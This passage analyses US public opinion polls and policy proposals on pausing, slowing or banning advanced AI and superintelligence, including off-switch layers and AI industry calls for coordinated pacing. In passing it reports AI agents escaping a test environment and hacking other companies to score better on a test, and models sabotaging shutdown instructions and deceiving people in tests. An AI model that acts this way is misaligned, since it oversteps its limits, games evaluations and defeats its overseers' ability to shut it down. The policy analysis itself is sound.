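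That is much closer to the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation than to the 21% who chose one over safety standards. When a question names no alternative, many respondents will compare the proposal with whatever is happening now. If they think companies are building powerful AI with few rules, the question is nearly the same as the institute's choice between a ban and no regulation. The dates, samples and proposals differ, so the two figures may be close partly by luck.

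The pause Verasight asked about would last until stronger rules arrived, so someone who wanted safety standards had a reason to support it. In the institute's survey, the same person had to choose between safety standards and a ban. It is unclear how long the pause would last, since Verasight's *The Age of AI* (2025) found that only 28% of Americans were confident the government could keep up with AI.

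Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports even higher support. In an online survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026, 72% supported "pausing or slowing" AI development to allow a closer check of each new model. Just Capital, which rates companies on their conduct, calls this support for "a pause" in much of the report, but the 72% includes anyone who wants only a slightly slower release schedule as well as those who want development to stop.

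Just Capital asked about the drawbacks of a pause separately. If AI development paused, 40% thought losing US technological or military dominance would be a major problem, and 33% said the same about competition from Chinese models. At least 12% of adults must have both supported pausing or slowing AI and seen lost dominance as a major problem, and the true share is probably higher. The survey doesn't show how many would have answered differently if the question about pausing or slowing had mentioned these drawbacks.

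In the Just Capital survey, 78% of people who used AI every day supported pausing or slowing it, while the heaviest users in Anthropic's survey were much less likely than other people to want AI to slow down or stop. This difference may be partly because frequent users have more definite opinions. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, they were at least as likely as other people to support a pause, but also more likely to oppose one. Daily users in the Just Capital survey were also more likely to call every one of the five listed costs a major problem, so some of them may give emphatic answers to every question.

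Mentioning a drawback doesn't always reduce support much. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said companies should get AI right "even if it means slower progress", and 23% favoured moving fast. But the poll paired moving fast with the risk of mistakes, which made slower progress easier to accept. The question would have been harder if moving fast had promised an earlier cure for a disease.

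### The same pattern with data centres

The institute asked similar questions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Respondents chose among no new data centres in their community, data centres with no AI-specific regulation, and data centres whose AI systems had to follow guardrails.

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails over no regulation | 73% to 6% | 20% |
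| No data centres over no regulation | 57% to 21% | 22% |
| Guardrails over no data centres | 47% to 38% | 15% |

Support for the same local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. Guardrails again ranked first, the ban second and no regulation last, but the gap between the top two was much smaller. Guardrails led by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points based on the survey's reported precision, so they are probably more popular than the ban, but only narrowly.

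The lead also comes almost entirely from Republicans, who preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%. Democrats split evenly at 44% each, and independents were nearly tied, at 42% to 41%. The institute reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from a question whose only alternative was an unregulated data centre, so respondents who wanted no data centre could express that only by answering "not sure".

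Support for a ban on local data centres may hold up better than support for a ban on powerful AI because the guardrails address fewer of the objections to data centres. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers. They would not reduce a data centre's noise or lower anyone's electricity bill, a frequent complaint in disputes over data centres.

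### What 86% agreed to

The survey's most popular proposal was an off switch. Of the respondents, 86% agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure. Agreement was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%), and somewhat lower among voters aged 18 to 34 (74%).

The statement as written gave respondents little reason to disagree, because it didn't mention a cost, a mechanism or who would control the switch. Two questions earlier, respondents had read that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI as it becomes more powerful, and that Congress should address it. That probably made an off switch seem more necessary.

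The agree-or-disagree format may have raised support a little further, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, because it asked the same 1,004 likely voters about shutdown in two ways in February 2026. When asked whether powerful AI must have mechanisms for operators to shut it down promptly, 83% agreed and 3% disagreed. They had also chosen between two longer statements, one favouring human control, including a dependable off switch, and the other arguing that mandatory oversight and hard control rules slow progress and block useful systems. The first was chosen by 77% and the second by 11%.

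Hearing the other side seems to have increased opposition from 3% to 11%, but support fell by only 6 points. The comparison is imperfect because the longer statement also included a call for companies to be honest about what their AI can do. Still, it suggests that the institute's 86% would remain a large majority if the question included an opposing argument.

People can want an off switch without being especially afraid of AI. The research firm Engagious tested campaign messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six proposals, including a company "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Focus groups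 can't show how common these views are, but these results suggest that an off switch polls better than regulation in general because it sounds like ordinary equipment.

Since 86% of voters wanted the off switch and 66% chose standards over a ban, at least 52% did both (86 + 66 − 100). Support for the off switch is therefore poor evidence of support for any other kind of halt.

### Where a shutdown could act

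A single AI system may run on thousands of chips in several buildings and serve millions of customers at once, so there is no obvious place for a switch. The three layers of control that the AI Policy Institute lists have different strengths and weaknesses:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments license access to specialised chips, or require chips that can prove to an outsider what they are running | Better at preventing a system from starting than at stopping one quickly |
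| Model access | The developer cuts off customers, removes dangerous abilities or shuts the model down in stages | Doesn't affect copies that other people hold |
| Power and network | The operator disconnects the data centre | Stops everything else in the building, and misses copies elsewhere |

Restricting model access is the most precise option because a developer can block one customer or one ability and leave everyone else's service running. It works only while the developer controls the model, so it is no use against a stolen copy or a model that the developer has published for anyone to download.

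Cutting the power is cruder but doesn't require the AI to cooperate. That matters because, as the institute notes, researchers have seen advanced models sabotage shutdown instructions in controlled tests. But an AI that had copied itself to another data centre would keep running. Chip controls could help prevent that by limiting where such a copy could run, but only if most of the relevant chips had them.

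None of these layers provides a guarantee, and the institute acknowledges that researchers treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. How strict the off-switch proposal is therefore depends on what "guaranteed" means. If it means that companies must make a serious effort, an off switch is a modest requirement that many could probably meet. If it means that no powerful AI may run until shutdown is certain to work, the most popular proposal in the survey could be as restrictive as the ban that only 21% preferred to standards.

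Pollsters would learn more by also specifying who controls the switch. Engagious gave control to the companies, and the Future of Life Institute gave it to "human operators". A company may be able to use the switch fastest, but it loses money whenever it does. The government wouldn't have that problem, but could misuse the switch for political reasons. Few Americans trust either to make decisions about AI, so naming one would probably reduce support for the proposal somewhat.

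### The institute's interest and its published questions

The AI Policy Institute now describes itself as an independent research organisation, but it was more candid about its aims in the earlier *New Poll*. There it said that the field needed a body to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it wanted to pressure lawmakers to act. On a fundraising page, the institute credits its polls with getting policymakers to take AI risk seriously. The page gives a 2026 budget of $3.87 million, about a quarter of it for polling, research and events.

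Mandatory safety standards won every comparison in the June survey, which gave the institute a result it could use. The fact that the ban lost to standards is only weak evidence of impartiality, because that loss makes standards look like the moderate choice.

The institute deserves credit for publishing every question and the full results, so readers can check its claims. The institute says in its report that the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". But the three choices between standards, a ban and no regulation include no counterargument, such as slower innovation, lost benefits or competition from China. The standards option does mention bioweapons and loss of control, which are reasons to choose it.

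Eight other questions included arguments from both sides on proposals such as safety testing, export controls and whistleblower protection. Support for these ranged from 55% to 71%, compared with 82% to 86% for the three agree-or-disagree statements about control, which included no objections. The proposals differ, so the lack of objections may explain only part of the gap.

Adding objections to the questions probably wouldn't change which option wins overall. One forced choice began with a warning that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation, and voters still preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. The 63% support for a ban over no regulation seems more likely to fall if the question includes a fair counterargument, such as that other countries might keep building more powerful AI. Many of the people in that 63% weren't strongly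 attached to a ban.

The order of the options may also have affected the results. In the published questions, the ban is listed second where it gets 63% and first where it gets 21%. The local data-centre ban is also listed second where it gets more support and first where it gets less. The institute says it used neutral ordering, but the published results don't show whether it rotated the options. An order effect of a few points couldn't explain the 42-point difference, though it could explain some of the 19-point difference on data centres.

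The institute also points to a 2023 study in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word and got similar results. This gives some reassurance about the institute's opt-in respondents, at least as they were in 2023, but not about its questions, because a one-sided question would produce similar results on both panels.

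## Public consent as a condition: the proposed ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* says the prohibition should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The second condition would let the public refuse a superintelligence even if scientists had already agreed it was safe.

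### Who signed and who didn't

The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists signatories who agree on little else. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed, as did the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from the same petition run by another campaign group, Ekō.

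In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an earlier one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not commit their companies to anything. The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urges Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk to sign the new statement, because all three have said they would slow down if they could or wish they had more time.

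Their usual reason for not slowing down is that others would carry on. A March 2026 data-centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites Hassabis as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Neither was explaining why he hadn't signed the Statement. The argument would be a fairly weak reason not to sign, because a legal prohibition would also bind a company's domestic competitors, and signing doesn't oblige anyone to stop first. In July 2026, both men made proposals that would let development continue. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Amodei called for mandatory safety testing.

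### What the institute's survey asked

The institute released the Statement with a survey of 2,000 American adults, which the research firm Bryson Gillette conducted by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) says the firm selected all respondents at random and gives a margin of error of ±2.2 points, though that margin means little if the panel was opt-in.

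Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which supporters expected to bring enormous benefits and critics warned carried extreme risks. They then rated six possible benefits as reasons to build such systems and six risks as reasons not to. This is a fairer introduction than most polls on a halt provide, though it also said that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

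| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |
| *Rated separately:* support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | 73% |
| *Rated separately:* support an immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% |

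The first two rows add up to 64%, the same as the share who supported the pause, but the two figures come from different questions. The rows concern only superhuman AI, while the pause would cover "advanced AI" more broadly. Respondents could support both the pause (64%) and heavy regulation (73%), and at least 37% did (73 + 64 − 100).

Only 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible", which Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) equates with support for the status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further, saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes the 16% with ambiguous views and about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, which is arguably how companies are building it now. The question format also matters,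 since 39% of daily AI users supported "unrestricted development" when respondents rated it separately instead of choosing it over alternatives.

In the survey's ratings of risks, 66% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23%, oddly, called it a bad one. Some of the 23% may have thought the risk too remote to matter, but others probably misread the question and meant that extinction would be bad. If so, the survey somewhat understates how seriously people take the risk.

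Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. This doesn't quite show that understanding AI makes people cautious, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who have heard about those abilities have probably been reading about the dangers of AI.

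When asked who should decide whether and how to develop such AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first, national regulatory agencies a close second, independent scientific organisations third, and the companies developing the technology fourth. The companies came first among people who scored low on the test and among those who wanted development to go ahead. Two of the public's top three choices were scientific organisations, so on this evidence many people might consider the Statement's first condition sufficient.

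### From the Statement to a bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quotes him saying that the American people "and people throughout the world must determine that future".

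The bill itself has no consent condition. Its ban on superintelligence is permanent, whatever scientists or the public come to think, although a later Congress could repeal it like any other law. Its definition of superintelligence is also much broader than the Statement's:

| Document | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |
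| Bill summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so; or AI able to disempower humanity |
| Bill text, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks; or AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

The early wording of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* might have covered a product already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Dropping "match" and requiring "most" tasks narrowed the definition, but a court would still have to decide which humans the AI must outperform. Outperforming the average adult at most tasks is a much lower standard than outperforming every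 expert.

The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar described the provision as a ban on systems that display these characteristics. Since researchers have already observed AI models deceiving people in tests, the bill, if read strictly, could outlaw models far short of superintelligence.

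The pause, a separate measure, would start at once and cover AI systems whose training took $10^{25}$ or more arithmetic operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and the department's approval before releasing a system to the public. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies.

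Those conditions for ending the pause depend largely on the president, who would have to staff the department. None of them depends on public opinion. Trump opposes this kind of regulation and describes AI as a race that America must win, yet under this bill he could restart advanced development only by setting up the regulator. A president who favoured a halt could prolong the pause by hiring slowly.

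### Two-thirds support, and an uncertain future

The progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters a week after the announcement and two weeks before the sponsors released the text. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

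Common Dreams paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, and names no sponsor apart from the pollster. By its account, voters judged a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligent programs permanently. The question combined two policies, so a voter who supported the pause but opposed the ban could not answer accurately. Voters also couldn't have considered the final definition of superintelligence, because nobody had published it.

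The 68% can be reconciled with the AI Policy Institute survey, in which only 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI over safety standards, because the Sanders and Casar bill includes both. For AI below superintelligence, the halt lasts only until safety rules exist, so someone who prefers standards could reasonably support the bill as a way of getting them.

Politicians have been more hesitant. In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI chiefs to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at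 OpenAI.

The bill has not become law. It had no number when its sponsors released the text on 23 September, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What would count as buy-in

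The Statement doesn't specify how to measure "strong public buy-in" or how much would be enough. The closest measure is in the institute's own survey, which counts people as "bought in" if they want superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. By that standard, buy-in is 16%.

But the survey measured buy-in under current conditions, and the Statement would consult the public about a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe. The 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first would then have what they asked for. If all of them accepted the scientists' word, buy-in would rise to

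$$16 + 34 = 50\%$$

and to 66% if everyone with ambiguous views joined them. The 30% who said "never" would presumably still object. Whether half to two-thirds of the public is "strong" buy-in is exactly what the Statement leaves open, and a government applying it would have to pick a number.

A poll would be a poor way to decide, because the result depends heavily on the wording. A referendum would at least fix one wording in advance and give both sides time to campaign. But the United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so the realistic American option is an act of Congress. Legislators can hear evidence and bargain over details, and voters can remove them afterwards. An act of Congress is a weaker test of consent if candidates won't say where they stand.

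It is also unclear whose consent counts. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complained that no AI developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK" and added that the institute had asked, but it polled only 2,000 people in one country. A superintelligence built in California would affect people everywhere, so Scharpf's warning about people who had no vote applies here too. A worldwide poll might not show support for a ban, since people in India and Nigeria trust AI far more than Americans do. China's agreement would matter most after America's, but that consent would come from its government rather than its people.

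### Why building should need consent when forbidding doesn't

The Statement requires public buy-in to lift the prohibition but not to impose it. In practice, a democratic government would need some public support to pass a ban, but an ordinary majority in the legislature could impose it. Lifting the ban would take "strong" support, so a large minority could keep it in place.

One defence of requiring public consent to build superintelligence, but not to ban it, is that the risk falls on everybody, including people who want nothing to do with AI. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but not to refrain from operating. The comparison is imperfect because a patient decides only for themselves, whereas a ban would also deny superintelligence to people who want it and would accept the risk.

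A better argument for the ban is that a government can lift it if it turns out to be a mistake, but may be unable to undo the creation of something that outperforms everyone at strategy. Prince Harry said when he signed that "there is no second chance". But delay also does irreversible harm if people die of conditions that a superintelligence would have cured. In the institute's survey, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Supporters of the ban such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari reply that controllable AI tools can deliver the benefits more safely. If that is right, a ban would sacrifice much less, though nobody yet knows how much such tools can do.

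The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, denies that the Statement is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He says it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. That reasonably describes the first condition but not the second, which would allow the public to say no for reasons unrelated to safety, such as not wanting machines to replace human work.

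Some critics think no technology could meet the Statement's condition of scientific consensus and public buy-in. The blogger thezvi defends the Statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, where one reader commented that neither the printing press nor the car met that condition in advance. This is probably true and would be a serious objection to a general rule for inventions. It is a weaker objection to a rule that covers only superintelligence, because few inventors of earlier technologies warned that their work might kill everyone.

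The policy writer Dean Ball objected that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a body strong enough to enforce a ban worldwide would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Ball also said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under that rule. Scientists may indeed be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without experimenting on systems close to it, which a cautious regulator would forbid.

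Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement, and this seems right. A country can end child labour within its borders whatever its neighbours do, but it can't protect itself from a superintelligence built abroad. Sanders and Casar acknowledge this problem, since their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but it would also start the American pause without waiting for one, which some people in the industry oppose.

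Consent can also come from persuasion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, recalls colleagues saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let them build it. Requiring public buy-in would give companies even more reason to do that, and they could spend heavily on advertising and use their own persuasive AI. Requiring scientific consensus as well limits this risk, because winning over the public would not be enough to lift the ban.

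## AI company staff and chiefs ask for a slowdown, and the public is polled

Until the summer of 2026, most people who wanted AI development to slow down worked outside AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how that changed. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test. A week later, staff from several rival companies made a joint request to the US government.

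### A request for tools

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It said that society might want more time, but that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all together. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

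Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Without it, a company that slowed down would have to trust its rivals' claims that they were slowing down too.

The signers wanted the option of a pause later, with support from a third party, but did not ask anyone to slow down in July. "They don't want a pause," said Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them.

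The wording was mild enough for the companies to accept. Sam Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape it. The signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

### Amodei's essay

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

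On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow how fast they improve their models. One reason was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that AI agents could act together in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

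Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI might behave. Now researchers can study deception and cheating in real systems. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

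| Step | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company alone | Give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies, with government help | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Agree on whatever limits they can, and find ways to check compliance |

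ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would outlaw a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would require governments to test models before release. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

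He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He was asking for a slowdown but defined it loosely, since the plan sets no target for how fast AI should advance.

### Who agreed and who objected

Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly posted that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. Altman, the most specific of the three, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

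Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". That goes slightly further than Amodei, because it allows for stopping. Altman, however, has said that pacing doesn't mean a stop and that progress will remain rapid.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes some technology leaders as bristling at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Opinion was also divided within Meta, whose chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement and warned that society might not be ready for the current rate of progress.

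President Trump objected that slowing down would give China an advantage. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said much the same on the day Coxon resigned: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

This is a serious objection to an American slowdown that China doesn't join. Amodei answered that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Whether that is true depends on how far ahead the United States is. If its lead is shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, his plan can preserve the lead only if China also slows down, and he concedes that Chinese cooperation would be hard to get. The objection is much weaker against the first step, because putting outside evaluators at Anthropic would give up little of the American lead even if China did nothing.

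### What 1,171 signatures show about developers

The website for *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,171 employees at one count, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 the day after publication. The share of eligible employees who signed is unknown because there is no count of how many could have. If 10,000 could have signed, 1,200 signatures would be 12% of them. If 50,000 could have, it would be 2.4%. The number eligible depends on which firms count as frontier AI companies, and whether everyone at Google could sign or only those who work on AI. The list includes people from Thinking Machines, a much younger company, and from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit.

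The signatories are also not a random sample. People who didn't sign may have opposed a slowdown, thought the request too weak, never seen it, or preferred to keep their politics private.

Employees probably felt pressure both to sign and not to sign, and nobody knows which was stronger. Someone whose chief executive or chief scientist had signed needed little courage to do the same, and may have felt that colleagues expected it. But many employees own company shares that could lose value if development slowed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for stock market listings.

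People who signed the same text wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that signing would help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and he wanted companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily. Both could sign because the text says only that society "may need the option" to buy time, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many developers wanted a slowdown, let alone a halt.

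The list of signatories is more informative about the people at the top, because there are few of them. The heads of science at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines all signed, which makes it hard to argue that worry about the speed of AI was confined to a few disgruntled researchers.

Some extremely worried staff stay at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He stayed, saying he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". The two seem to have disagreed less about the risk than about whether working at Anthropic reduces it.

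### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that critics have accused Anthropic of it.

Pacing could benefit the leading companies in several ways. A limit on how fast anyone may advance makes it harder for smaller rivals to catch up, and large companies can spread the cost of meeting standards over more customers. An agreement among competitors to hold back may also resemble the deals that antitrust law exists to prevent, which is one reason some of the coordination Amodei wants would need government support. He says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A suspicious reader could take protecting that advantage as the motive, though a more generous one would reply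 that companies are unlikely to accept any plan that would make them lose their position.

Many Americans were suspicious of industry-written AI rules before the September call. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. But 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. People seem to object more to companies writing the rules than to the kinds of rules some companies now say they want.

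The best reply to the charge is Anthropic's one unilateral step, giving outside evaluators badges, laptops and access to its training processes. A company that wanted tame oversight would have little reason to do this. How much it counts depends partly on who picks the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish what they find. If Anthropic controls all three, the evaluators would be a much weaker check than a bank's regulatory supervisors, the precedent Amodei cites.

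A company's lobbying is another test of its sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it supports mandatory national safety requirements and state laws that strengthen safety. Its lobbying is compatible with that position if it simply prefers a national rule to a patchwork of state ones. But Congress has passed no such rule, so defeating a state's audit requirement leaves companies there with no mandatory audit.

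None of this settles whether a slowdown is a good idea, because a rule can make money for the companies that asked for it and still protect the public.

### Why they don't simply slow down themselves

The second charge is that executives are asking governments to make them slow down when, as ABC News notes, the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time.

Their usual answer is that a company which slows down alone loses ground and makes nobody safer. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. With made-up scores for two companies, where a higher number is better and the first company's score comes first:

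| | Second company slows | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **First company slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First company races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second company slows, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the second races, the first gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. So the first races either way, and the second reasons in the same way. Each ends up with 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed.

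Under these scores, a company's best outcome is to race while its rival holds back, but the executives' warnings suggest otherwise. Pachocki wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. A company that believed this would prefer a joint slowdown to winning a race that might end in catastrophe. If racing alone is worth only 2, each company does best by slowing when it expects the other to slow, and by racing when it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

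In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would break an agreement to slow down unless somebody punished violations. In an assurance game, each company only needs good evidence that the others are keeping to the agreement, which embedded evaluators could provide. If the executives believe what they say about the danger, verification might be much of what an agreement needs. If they are more tempted by commercial gain than they admit, governments would have to enforce the limits.

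Companies can also stop some things without waiting for rivals. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its model development, deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. In its safety policy, the company pledges to pause development at the highest level of risk until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the attack may have shown that OpenAI had reached that level, though the company hadn't confirmed it. Competition is therefore a weaker excuse for failing to stop after a specific warning than for not slowing down in general.

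A slowdown is harder to achieve because investors well outside the industry could lose money. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. But OpenAI said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which is a small sign that it would accept a cost.

### What the polls asked in September

Four days after the essay, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. There was some optimism, especially about scientific advances, but more pessimism.

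Quinnipiac University published the most detailed results on 30 September:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What US companies should do about the pace of development (one of four options) | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 23% another option or no answer |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Which worries them more | 52% humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% autonomous AI agents |
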